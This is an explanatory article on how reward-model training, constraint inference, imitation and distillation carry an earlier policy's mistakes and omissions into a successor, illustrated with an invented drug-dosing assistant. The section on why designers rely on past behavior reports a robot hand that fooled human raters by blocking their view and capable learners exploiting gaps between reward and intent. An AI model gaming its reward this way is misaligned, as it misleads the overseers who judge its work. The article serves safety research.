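# Inherited Blind Spots in Training That Treats an Earlier Policy's Behavior as Safe

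## What it means to treat an earlier policy's behavior as safe

Engineers training an AI system often have a record of how a person or system did the same job before, such as an expert's demonstrations, a hospital's logged decisions, or the outputs of last year's model. Many training methods treat that record as a standard of safety. A method may copy the record outright, infer rules from it, or let the new system pursue a higher score only while it stays close to the old one. Any of these methods can pass the old system's mistakes to the new one as safe behavior. They can also lead the new system to leave out useful things the old one never did.

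### Policies, rewards and a dosing question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from *rewards*, numbers that score its actions. The system learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the model is the policy. An *earlier policy* can be a previous model, a decision maker whose choices were logged, or a human *demonstrator*, who performs the task for a machine to learn from.

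In an invented example, patients ask a medical assistant for the dose of a drug, and some of them have kidney disease. The current model's response gives the standard dose immediately (A) with probability 0.98 and begins with a question about kidney function (B) with probability 0.02. The developer wants to train a successor that is no more dangerous than the model patients already use.

The probabilities are made up, but the medical problem is real. Healthy kidneys clear many drugs from the body at the right speed. The National Kidney Foundation's *Medication Dosing and Kidney Disease* explains that when kidney function falls, a drug may build up, and some medicines then need a lower dose or a different schedule. According to the CDC's *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (March 2026), about 14% of American adults have kidney disease, and 87% of those who have it do not know. (The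 first figure may be somewhat high, since it rests on a single measurement per person.) So if a thousand patients who resemble American adults write to the assistant, about 140 of them have kidney disease, and the current model gives roughly 137 of those the standard dose without asking a question. Not all would come to harm, because many drugs need no adjustment. Suppose that this drug does need one, and that B asks for a recent test result, because most people with kidney disease would sincerely answer "no" if asked whether they have kidney problems.

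### Measuring how far a new policy has moved

Several training methods need a number for the distance between the successor and the model it replaces. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two policies P and Q over the same actions x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Each action contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The result is zero only if the policies are identical. It depends on which policy comes first, because the weights come from the first one.

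Write π for the successor and π_ref for the current model, and let the successor ask about kidney function half the time. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.02) ≈ −0.336 + 1.609 ≈ 1.27 nats

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.5) ≈ 0.659 − 0.064 ≈ 0.60 nats

The 1.27 comes from B, which the successor does often and the current model hardly ever did. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this direction the reverse KL and notes that it grows large when the new model puts substantial probability where the old one put little. The formula doesn't depend on whether the rare action is good, so a successor that starts asking a necessary question gets the same number as one that starts recommending a dangerous dose, if the old model did both equally rarely.

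The other direction, forward KL, grows large when the successor stops doing something the old model did often. If the successor always asked, reverse KL would be ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats, but forward KL would be infinite, because the old model gives probability 0.98 to an action the new one never takes. Lambert shows that ordinary training on examples, which teaches a model to give them high probability, amounts to minimizing forward KL.

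The *support* of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives nonzero probability or, for practical purposes, more than negligible probability. If the current model had never asked about kidneys, B would be outside its support, and any successor that ever asked would have infinite reverse KL. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the reverse KL is usually finite, but it grows as the current model's probability of asking shrinks.

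KL divergence matters here because of its role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people judge samples of the model's output, often by choosing the better of two responses. Second, another model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgments. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to get a high predicted score, usually minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference model*. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which this stage of training started. The penalty is weighted by β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026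 use this kind of KL penalty. The ideal result of such training is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, so the old probabilities remain a factor in the new ones.

### Why designers lean on past behavior

Developers rely on the earlier policy because they rightly distrust the reward, which covers only the part of the goal that somebody managed to write down or judge. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object, using the judgments of people watching two-dimensional images. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the viewer, which looked the same to them. Someone rating the dosing assistant has a similar problem, because they can see from the chat whether an answer was prompt and clear, but not how well the patient's kidneys work.

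*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a reward which only rarely differs from the designers' real aims can still lead to very bad outcomes, because a capable learner seeks out the places where the two differ. Stronger optimization makes this worse. The common remedy, which the title describes, is to keep the new policy close to one that people already trust. If the old assistant practically never told anyone to swallow twenty tablets, a successor held close to it in reverse KL will practically never do so either, even if a flaw in the reward favors that answer. This protection does not require anyone to list the disasters in advance, but it reduces performance somewhat, because the best available policy may lie outside the permitted distance.

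Cohen and colleagues need the "trusted" policy only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, a qualification that is easy to forget once the method is running. A developer may have excellent grounds to trust the dosing assistant not to recommend a lethal overdose, but none to trust its habit of skipping the kidney question. The KL penalty cannot separate these two behaviors, so it protects both equally.

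People usually justify the broader trust by pointing out that the old policy has run for a long time without a known disaster. That argument moves from "this was done" to "no harm was recorded" to "this is safe", and each step needs further evidence.

While investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers and managers had made the same mistake. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and officials took this as evidence that eroded seals were acceptable. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius. Since a seal in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all.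 The erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and since nobody understood what determined its depth, nobody could say that it would stop at a third the next time.

The same mistake is easy to make with the dosing log. It records that the assistant immediately gave the standard dose thousands of times, but not whether the patients were fine afterward. Someone who grows confused a week later may never write back, so the log would miss that harm. Even if the records were perfect and a thousand conversations contained no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence and assuming the cases are independent. For the 140 patients with kidney disease, the people actually at risk, the same clean record rules out only rates above about 2%. The overall figure looks reassuring mostly because it includes 860 people whom the missing question could not have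 hurt.

### Blind spots, and the two kinds of fault

A *blind spot* is a kind of situation in which a policy errs systematically and its own data or tests do not show it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the term for agents that train in a simulator and then act in the real world. Many real situations can look identical to such an agent. A situation as the agent perceives it is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations behind it. In the paper's example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances will confidently keep driving when it should pull over for one. One bad outcome is therefore enough to prove a blind spot, but acceptable outcomes cannot rule one out, however many there are.

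Their definition covers errors that arise because the agent lacks information. The dosing assistant fits it well. A patient with failing kidneys and a patient with healthy ones can type the same sentence, and the model can't learn from that sentence which of them is writing, no matter how much it trains on it. Action B would supply the missing information, so losing it does more damage than its 2% share of the responses suggests. The broader sense of the term also includes errors that a policy has enough information to avoid but that its raters and tests miss.

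A new policy can inherit two kinds of blind spots. A *fault of commission* is an unsafe behavior that the training method labels safe because the earlier policy shows it, such as immediately giving the standard dose to a patient who cannot clear the drug. A *fault of omission* is a good or necessary behavior that the method excludes or penalizes because the earlier policy rarely or never shows it, such as asking about the patient's kidneys. In this example, a single habit produces both faults. A reviewer can find the wrong doses by checking the log against the patients' test results, but the log doesn't show where a question is missing, so the reviewer must already know that it should have been asked.

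Training methods also have difficulty interpreting the absence of an action. An expert may have avoided the action because it was dangerous, had no occasion for it, or never thought of it, and the record looks the same in each case. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods for learning safety rules from expert demonstrations typically forbid everything the expert did not do.

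In medicine, doing less is not always safer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the systems failed to recommend an appropriate action. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst model.

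Real systems also make omissions much like the one in the dosing example. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 everyday questions about two common painkillers. For 42 of the questions, the right response was that the patient hadn't given enough information to decide, usually because a dose or a time was missing. The weakest model recognized 7% of these and the best 79%. Giving the models the official dosing facts improved their overall accuracy but could make them more likely to overlook missing information. Knowing a rule and noticing that one lacks the facts to apply it seem to be partly separate skills. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a study of automated medication reviews in British general practice, found 42 patients for whom the system acted before gathering the information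 it needed.

Safety tests can have the same blind spot as the policy they evaluate. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored medical answers separately for harmful content and harmful omissions, using scenarios written so that caution conflicts with good care. One automated grader found harmful omissions in 551 responses. A second grader, using a different rubric, gave 477 of those a score of zero for omission. Two physicians who applied the second rubric agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the fault lay in the rubric and that a more capable grader would have repeated it. A developer who used a test with that rubric to certify a reference model would have certified its omissions too.

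### Five ways to reuse past behavior

How much of a fault survives depends on what a method takes from the earlier policy. Some methods extract rules. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the demonstrations are safe and search for more efficient ways to do the same task. They infer that any more efficient way the expert passed up must have been unsafe. *Imitation* trains the new policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions without extracting rules. A *behavior prior* is a distribution over actions, estimated from past behavior, that steers or limits later training without determining its result. In *distillation*, a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs or probabilities. Developers also use model outputs more loosely, as material for new training sets.

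KL divergence is used in more than one of these roles. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between penalizing divergence from a baseline policy and limiting divergence between successive policies during training. Limiting each step keeps training stable, but the policy can still move far from where it began over many small steps. A penalty relative to a fixed reference model keeps pulling the policy back toward that model.

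| Way of reusing past behavior | What it takes from the earlier policy | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred constraints | The edge of what the demonstrator did, as the edge of the *safe set*, the actions that training permits | If B is missing from the demonstrations, the inferred rules may forbid it |
| Copying | The action probabilities themselves | The successor asks about kidneys roughly 2% of the time |
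| Priors and boundaries | A distribution or set of usual actions | B starts with little weight, or drops out if the cutoff lies above 0.02 |
| KL penalty | The reference model's probabilities, which the reward then shifts | Asking more often incurs a penalty, and a larger β raises it |
| Reused outputs | A finite sample of responses | A sample of 100 responses has a 13% chance of containing no B at all |

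## Inferring a safe set from demonstrations

The most literal way to treat past behavior as safe is to label every demonstration "safe" and compute a boundary from those labels. The designer then doesn't have to write the rules down. For example, a good driver keeps a sensible distance from other cars without being able to give a formula for it, but a learner with enough recordings might recover one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general task as inferring the implicit constraints that experts adhere to. But demonstrations show only permitted behavior, so each method has to add an assumption about where the safe region ends.

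### The convex hull of the demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, work with a *constrained Markov decision process*, a reinforcement learning problem that has costs as well as rewards. In each state s the agent takes an action a, which may add to one or more costs, such as time spent too close to another car. A policy π is safe if every expected total cost stays within its limit:

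J_j(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · c_j(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ_j for every j

Here c_j is the j-th cost, ξ_j is its limit, t counts the steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The learner isn't given the costs, the limits or the rewards that the demonstrators were pursuing. It is given a list of measurable features f(s, a), such as speed and distance. The method assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights φ_j. A policy's *feature expectations*, f(π), are its features added up over time with the same discount. They represent the whole policy as one point in space, and each of its costs is J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π).

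Suppose two demonstrators satisfy a limit ξ, and a third policy's feature expectations lie on the line between theirs, at λ·f(π₁) + (1 − λ)·f(π₂) for some λ between 0 and 1. Its cost is the same mixture of their costs, so it is also at most ξ, and the third policy is safe whatever the weights and the limit are. The argument extends to any number of demonstrators. Every policy whose point falls in their *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all their points, is safe. The flat faces of the hull become the inferred constraints, and an ordinary constrained learning algorithm can maximize a new reward inside them.

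Lindner and colleagues also prove that a learner with no information beyond the demonstrations cannot guarantee that any policy outside the hull is safe. For each such policy, some set of rewards and costs would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe.

The theorem's premise is that every demonstrator satisfied the limits. In a simple case where one did not, expected harm is the only feature, one demonstrator scores 0.1, another scores 0.3, and the true limit, which the learner does not know, is 0.2. The hull is the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, so the method certifies the second demonstrator's policy, which does one and a half times the permitted harm, along with everything between 0.2 and 0.3. If the new reward favors fast answers and fast answers do more harm, the optimizer will select a policy that scores 0.3.

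The method also forbids a policy with expected harm of 0.05, or of zero, because those values lie outside the interval. Nothing in the algorithm's input indicates that less harm is better, and for a feature like speed, too little can also be dangerous. A designer who knows which direction is safer can delete the lower limit and keep the upper one at 0.3, but often the designer has overlooked the direction. If two earlier dosing assistants asked about kidney function in 2% and 5% of conversations, and that share is one of the features, then a successor that asks in half of its conversations is outside the hull.

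Adding demonstrators does not correct the error at 0.3, because a new demonstrator can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. Adding fifty careful doctors would leave the upper end where the careless one put it. Measuring each demonstrator more precisely doesn't help either. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of samples needed to estimate feature expectations from logs. If each conversation counts as a single step, about 18,400 conversations per demonstrator are enough to keep the resulting error within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The developer would then have a precise estimate of the second demonstrator's score of 0.3, but would still certify that score as safe.

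The averages can also hide who is harmed. If all the harm fell on the 14% of patients with kidney disease, an average of 0.1 would mean harm to about 71% of them. The hull can keep harm to that group within a limit only if some feature measures it separately.

Varied demonstrators do reduce the other fault, the exclusion of good policies. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators act optimally or nearly optimally for sufficiently varied rewards, the reward lost by staying in the hull shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrators grows. In a simulated road intersection, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. When the hull was small, the optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it, and the system fell back on a controller that stood still before the intersection.

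The driving policies stayed safe even when the demonstrations contained only turns and the new task was to go straight, or when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive. But the researchers had generated the demonstrations by optimizing under the true constraints, so the demonstrations were safe by construction. They name the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that methods of this kind usually assume infallible experts, who are unlikely to be available in real settings.

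The hull also becomes impractical to compute with as many features as a language model has. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) keeps a region with flat faces but fits it as a classifier, using examples that people or attack tests have labeled safe or unsafe. This replaces the assumption about demonstrators with one about labels. If annotators who see only the chat label a standard dose given promptly as safe, the classifier learns to put it inside the safe region.

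### Inferring danger from what the expert passed up

Another family of methods tries to recover the missing unsafe examples from the expert's choices. Chou and colleagues treat any trajectory the expert passed up as unsafe if it would have scored better on the task's objective. They divide the space into cells and sample better-scoring trajectories that obey the known physics. Then they search for maps of the unsafe region in which every demonstration crosses only safe cells and every better-scoring trajectory crosses at least one unsafe cell.

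A grid of 25 cells has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. After four demonstrations, Chou and colleagues found 256 that agreed with the safe labels alone, and only 3 that also agreed with the inferred unsafe trajectories. No further demonstration could have distinguished between those three, because no task offered a shortcut through just one of the doubtful cells. In general, the method can prove a state unsafe only if that state lies within one time step's movement of the edge of the unsafe region. It leaves the interior undecided, along with any unvisited state that would not have improved the expert's trajectory. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, applies the same rule to randomly simulated actions.

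The rule assumes that the expert knew about the higher-reward option and wanted it. Take a demonstrator who never asks about kidneys. If the developer's reward counts only speed, asking scores lower than answering directly, and the method draws no conclusion about asking. Improving the reward to give proper credit for a careful answer makes the omission worse, because asking then scores higher than what the demonstrator did and the method infers that asking must be forbidden.

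If a demonstrator breaks the rules, for example by cutting a corner, the method treats the corner as safe. It also has few routes left to label unsafe, because few are more efficient than the one demonstrated.

Inverse constraint learning turns the comparison into a loop. A learner maximizes the reward under the current constraint, a classifier finds states that the learner visits and the expert does not, and those states become costly in the next round. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, worked out what an ideal version recovers. In its first round, the classifier's score for a state s is

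ĉ(s) = ln [ ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ]

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. Experts avoid trees, but they also avoid any position from which a crash has become inevitable, so the method recovers that larger set. The proof requires the expert to visit every safe state with some probability. Demonstrations of many tasks make this more plausible, but in a test with about 200 of them, Qadri and colleagues still attributed the classification errors to places the expert had not covered.

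Their result matters when a successor is more capable than the system it learns from. A car that turns slowly must keep farther from the tree, and a nimble car trained with the slow car's constraint will keep that distance too, even though it doesn't need to. Similarly, an assistant could learn to refuse certain dosing questions that it could answer safely, because the old model could not look up test results and may have been right to refuse them.

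### Labeling the edge of the data unsafe

Control engineers want a guarantee that a system which starts safe will stay safe. A *control barrier function* h provides one. It assigns a number to each state x, and the safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For every state in and around that set, some available control u must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, some control must be able to stop it from falling at all.

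Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn a barrier function h from safe trajectories. They draw a small ball around each recorded state, join the balls into one region, sample points from a thin layer just outside it, and require h to be negative at those points. The negative labels keep the certified region within the data and don't reflect any observed failures. If the samples are dense enough, h is smooth enough and the physics is known, the system can provably stay close to where the expert has been. This protects people only if the states around the expert's path were safe. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the guarantee to imperfect models and camera images.

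Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, tested how much the artificial labels matter. They explain that Lindemann and colleagues' method labels the outermost recorded states as unsafe, so it treats some of the expert's own behavior as unsafe. They instead labeled states with inverse constraint learning, using a known controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety. In the simplest of their four simulations, a robot steered around a circular obstacle. Neither method caused a collision, but the earlier method reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs, compared with 80.6% for inverse constraint learning. With a simulated car, the earlier method collided in 69.3% of runs, compared with 1.8% for inverse constraint learning.

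For comparison, Yang and Sibai also trained a barrier on the true safety labels. A simulated quadrotor collided in 17.1% of runs with their method, which doesn't use those labels, and in 1.5% with the barrier that does. Even in the simplest simulation, their method marked open space far from the obstacle as unsafe because no demonstration went there. Its results were also highly sensitive to the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing that threshold on validation data, but this requires some way to recognize a failure.

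### Tests with safe data only

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid both forbidding all unfamiliar states and trusting the reward in them. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, which makes unfamiliar states unattractive without banning them. A classifier estimates the probability p that a state belongs with the demonstrations, and the learner receives a penalty of ln p, which is mild for familiar-looking states and severe for strange ones. The algorithm also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a matched demonstrated one. The learner can therefore pass through unfamiliar states and learn to return to familiar ones.

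The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations, all with zero safety cost, for each of four simulated robot tasks. The table gives average safety cost per episode, with task reward in parentheses. The last column gives the results for a standard algorithm trained on the reward alone.

| Task | Human demonstrator | SafeQIL | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 0 (11.4) | 34.2 (5.3) | 49.2 (27.5) |
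| Circle within boundaries | 0 (24.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 392.2 (58.8) |
| Press buttons with a car | 0 (14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 299.3 (19.5) |
| Push an object with a car | 0 (7.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 245.4 (1.5) |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92%, which is useful if the alternative is no safety information at all. But the cost was still well above the demonstrator's zero, and the learner's total reward was negative in both car tasks. The button result also varied widely across the three training runs. So perfectly safe demonstrations did not produce a safe policy here, and real demonstrations may not be perfectly safe.

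Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also infer constraints from gains the expert passed up, but without needing to know the physics beforehand. Their method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's transitions. It then slightly changes the expert's actions, simulates the next few steps, and adds an estimate of the reward after that. If the altered version scores higher than the original, the method treats it as a probable violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics model and estimates of future reward are exact, but they do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

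In four simulated mazes, the unsafe areas that CF-KKT inferred had an average overlap score of 0.707 with the real ones. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The main competing method averaged 0.425, although it also had access to data that could include violations. On five robot locomotion tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to that method.

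A simpler experiment shows the effect of a slightly suboptimal expert. The researchers specified that the constraint was a wall and used the method to estimate its position, which was actually −3. The estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fit the conditions for optimality less well. The second estimate classifies nearly a unit of safe ground as unsafe. For the same robot, the competing method put the wall at −3.99, so nearly a unit of unsafe ground was classified as safe.

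### Checks before accepting an inferred boundary

All of these methods take demonstrated behavior as evidence of safety. They differ in how they treat behavior the demonstrator never showed, and in the assumption they use in place of evidence about it.

| Method | Treatment of something the demonstrator never did | Assumption in place of unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Permitted if its features are a mixture of demonstrated ones, otherwise forbidden | Every demonstrator met every limit, and the features capture all the costs |
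| Passed-up gains (Chou and colleagues; CF-KKT) | Probably unsafe if it would have paid, otherwise undecided or left to the fitted model | The expert knew the options and pursued the stated reward almost optimally |
| Inverse constraint learning | Unsafe if a reward-seeking learner goes there | The expert visited all safe states |
| Learned barrier functions | Unsafe just outside the data, and uncertified beyond | Safe behavior stays near the demonstrations |
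| SafeQIL | Less attractive the stranger it looks | Resemblance to the demonstrations indicates safety |

A reviewer can start with the demonstrators who determine the boundary. Recomputing the boundary without each demonstrator in turn shows which permissions depend on a single person's record. In the hull example, removing the second demonstrator removes every permission above 0.1, so that person's record should be checked first. The check should use what happened to patients afterward, separately for groups at higher risk.

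Contradictions between demonstrators are also worth looking for. With the method of Chou and colleagues, one person may take a shortcut that another's avoidance marks as unsafe, and the search for a consistent map can then fail. The developer learns from that failure that at least one demonstrator broke a rule or missed an opportunity. The convex hull gives no such warning, because it grows to include both people's demonstrations.

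The system should record whether it excludes a region because a failure was observed there, because the demonstrator passed up a gain there, or only because the region is absent from the data. Absent regions should get a third label, "unknown", until someone establishes that the demonstrator had the occasion, knowledge and tools to act differently. If the successor has better tools, old exclusions should be reviewed again, even if they were once correct.

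Then someone who knows the field but has not seen the logs should write down actions that good practice requires and run them through the boundary. For the dosing assistant, the list would include asking for a recent kidney test. The same person can supply cases known to have ended badly, or corrections that experts made at the time. The developer should keep some of these out of training and use them to set any threshold, then test the finished boundary on others. If the boundary rejects the request for a kidney test or accepts the standard dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, the developer should not use it, even if every theorem behind it is correct.

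## Copying a demonstrator or teacher model

The methods in the previous section try to work out the limits a demonstrator respected. Copying a person or another model skips that step. The copy can reproduce the source's faults and can also fail in ways the source never did.

### What behavior cloning optimizes

The simplest method is *behavior cloning*. Training minimizes the loss

L(π) = − Σ ln π(a | s)

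where the sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The loss is small when the new policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. What happened after the action does not enter the formula.

With enough data, the average loss in any one situation is

average loss = H(π_E) + KL(π_E‖π)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and H is its entropy, the part of the loss that comes from the demonstrator's own variability. Training can reduce only the second term, the forward KL, which is zero when the copy is exact. An exact copy of the dosing assistant that asks about kidney function 2% of the time has a loss of about 0.10 nats, while a successor that asks half the time has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore favors the exact copy, even though the successor is safer.

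An exact copy therefore keeps every fault of commission at its original frequency. If the drivers in a data set roll through a hypothetical 30% of stop signs, a perfect clone does the same, and more recordings from those drivers only bring an imperfect clone closer to 30%. (The rolling stops that Tesla recalled in 2022 were a feature the company had programmed, so they are not an example of this.) Unlike the convex hull, a clone improves with better demonstrators. If fifty careful doctors and one careless doctor contribute equally, the careless one supplies about 2% of the data, and the clone repeats that doctor's habits about 2% of the time.

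Real copies are never exact, and their mistakes create a further problem. Cloning trains the policy only on situations that the demonstrator reached, but in use the policy's own actions determine which situations come next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from the edge if the clone drifts there. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo and its collaborators, calls this problem *covariate shift* and lists it as one of cloning's two main drawbacks. The other is that cloning gives the policy no explicit information about what good driving is.

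Small errors matter much more when a clone cannot recover from them. Suppose a clone acts 15 times a second and makes a wrong move with probability 0.001 each time. Over ten seconds, or 150 steps, it has a 14% chance of making at least one wrong move. If it recovered at the next step, it would spend an average of 0.15 steps off course. If it never recovered, the average would be about 11 steps. Over twenty seconds without recovery, it would be about 41. In this worst case, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time spent off course.

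The dosing assistant has a similar data gap. Out of 10,000 logged conversations, about 200 begin with the question about kidney function, and about 28 of those involve a patient with kidney disease. The copy therefore has at most about 28 examples of what to do with a poor test result. If it asks the question more often than the old model did, it will encounter poor results more often than its training prepared it for.

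### When the demonstrator sees more than the copy

Cloning can also produce unsafe behavior from demonstrations that contain no mistakes. For example, a doctor might answer dosing questions with each patient's chart open. She gives the standard dose to the 86% with healthy kidneys and a reduced dose to the 14% with kidney disease. She never asks for test results because she can already see them in the chart.

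A developer then trains a model on her replies, but the model receives only the patients' messages. If the messages look the same for both groups, the loss is lowest when the model gives everyone the standard dose with probability 0.86 and the reduced dose with probability 0.14. Out of a thousand patients, about 120 with kidney disease get too much of the drug, and about 120 with healthy kidneys get too little. The model also never learns to ask patients about kidney disease. An audit of the doctor's own patients would find nothing wrong, since her behavior was safe given the information she had.

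*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) studies the *imitation gap* in driving, which arises when the demonstrator and the imitator observe the world differently. Imitation fails when the demonstrator's policy is no longer the best one given what the imitator can observe. The paper's example is a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. The car should slow down, but the recorded driver had no reason to, so the recordings contain no example of slowing down for fog.

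They first isolated the effect in a simulated maze of 13 by 13 cells. The expert always knew where the goal was, while the imitator could see it only from nearby. The imitator needed to explore, but the expert never demonstrated this because it always went straight to the goal. Cloning fell short of the best performance possible with the imitator's limited view. It succeeded when the expert had the same limited view and so demonstrated the search. The learner and the method were the same in both cases, so the expert's extra information caused the failure.

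More demonstrations from the same expert cannot close such a gap. Grislain and colleagues cite a proof that the learner always needs some prior information about the desired behavior. Nobody can write down a complete reward for good driving, but it is easy to list a few things a car must not do. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to add a penalty to the cloning loss. The simulated car lost one point for every time step it overlapped another vehicle and one for every time step it was off the road.

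The training data were about 153,000 recorded scenarios of human driving, and the experiments restricted the car's view in several ways. The table shows the share of test scenarios with at least one collision or one departure from the road.

| What the simulated car could observe | Collision: cloning → with penalty | Off the road: cloning → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the sensors recorded | 22.2% → 21.2% | 7.8% → 6.7% |
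| A circle of 6 meters | 23.5% → 22.7% | 5.7% → 4.5% |
| A circle of 4 meters | 24.3% → 24.3% | 7.2% → 4.3% |
| A cone of 4 meters | 25.2% → 24.7% | 8.3% → 7.0% |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% → 21.7% | 8.0% → 6.9% |

The penalty improved driving, but it reduced collisions only modestly, and they still happened in more than a fifth of scenarios. The driving results are also weaker evidence about the imitation gap than the maze results. The penalty helped the car with the full view about as much as most of the others, and a car that saw only 6 meters left the road less often than one that saw everything. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full view differs from a human's because, for example, the sensors don't record honking. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of this gap from those of cloning's other weaknesses.

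One detail does fit their explanation well. With the cone-shaped view, the most restricted one, the penalized car moved further from the human trajectories than the plain clone did but drove more safely. Cars trained with the penalty also braked hard when something came into view, whereas the human drivers had anticipated it and slowed smoothly.

Combining imitation with penalties was already familiar. In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recordings from San Francisco. They used a separate model to estimate how likely each ten-second segment was to end in a collision or near miss, so that they could compare methods on easy and hard cases. In the hardest scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning without imitation also did worse and made the car swerve and accelerate abruptly. The study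 is now mainly of historical interest. It measured failures in simulation, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

Lu and colleagues found that the penalty helped most where demonstrations are scarce. But a penalty corrects only the behavior it covers, which in both driving studies was colliding, leaving the road, or coming close to either. It does not apply to a car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty intersection, and the cloning loss still rewards that habit.

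### Distilling a teacher with a known error

Developers also copy models, most often by distilling a large teacher into a smaller, cheaper student. The older method trains the student on text the teacher generated, which is behavior cloning with a model as the demonstrator. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores every *token*, a word or piece of a word. This addresses covariate shift, because the student gets corrections in the situations it actually reaches, but those corrections can still be wrong.

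In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a mistake in teacher models to find out which mistakes pass to students. The models had to score eight items and return the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on examples in which the list had a 0.2 probability of ending after the seventh item. The teachers then dropped the last item in 19–22% of their answers, while the students had made that error in at most one of 808 samples.

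They distilled each student using either forward or reverse KL divergence, with everything else the same. Forward KL trains the student toward what the teacher would have written at each point, and reverse KL weights each correction by the student's own probabilities. Each run had 42 updates of 128 prompts each. For comparison, they also trained students directly on the teachers' answers for 71 updates. The last three columns show the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points.

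| Student | Teacher's error rate | Teacher's answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
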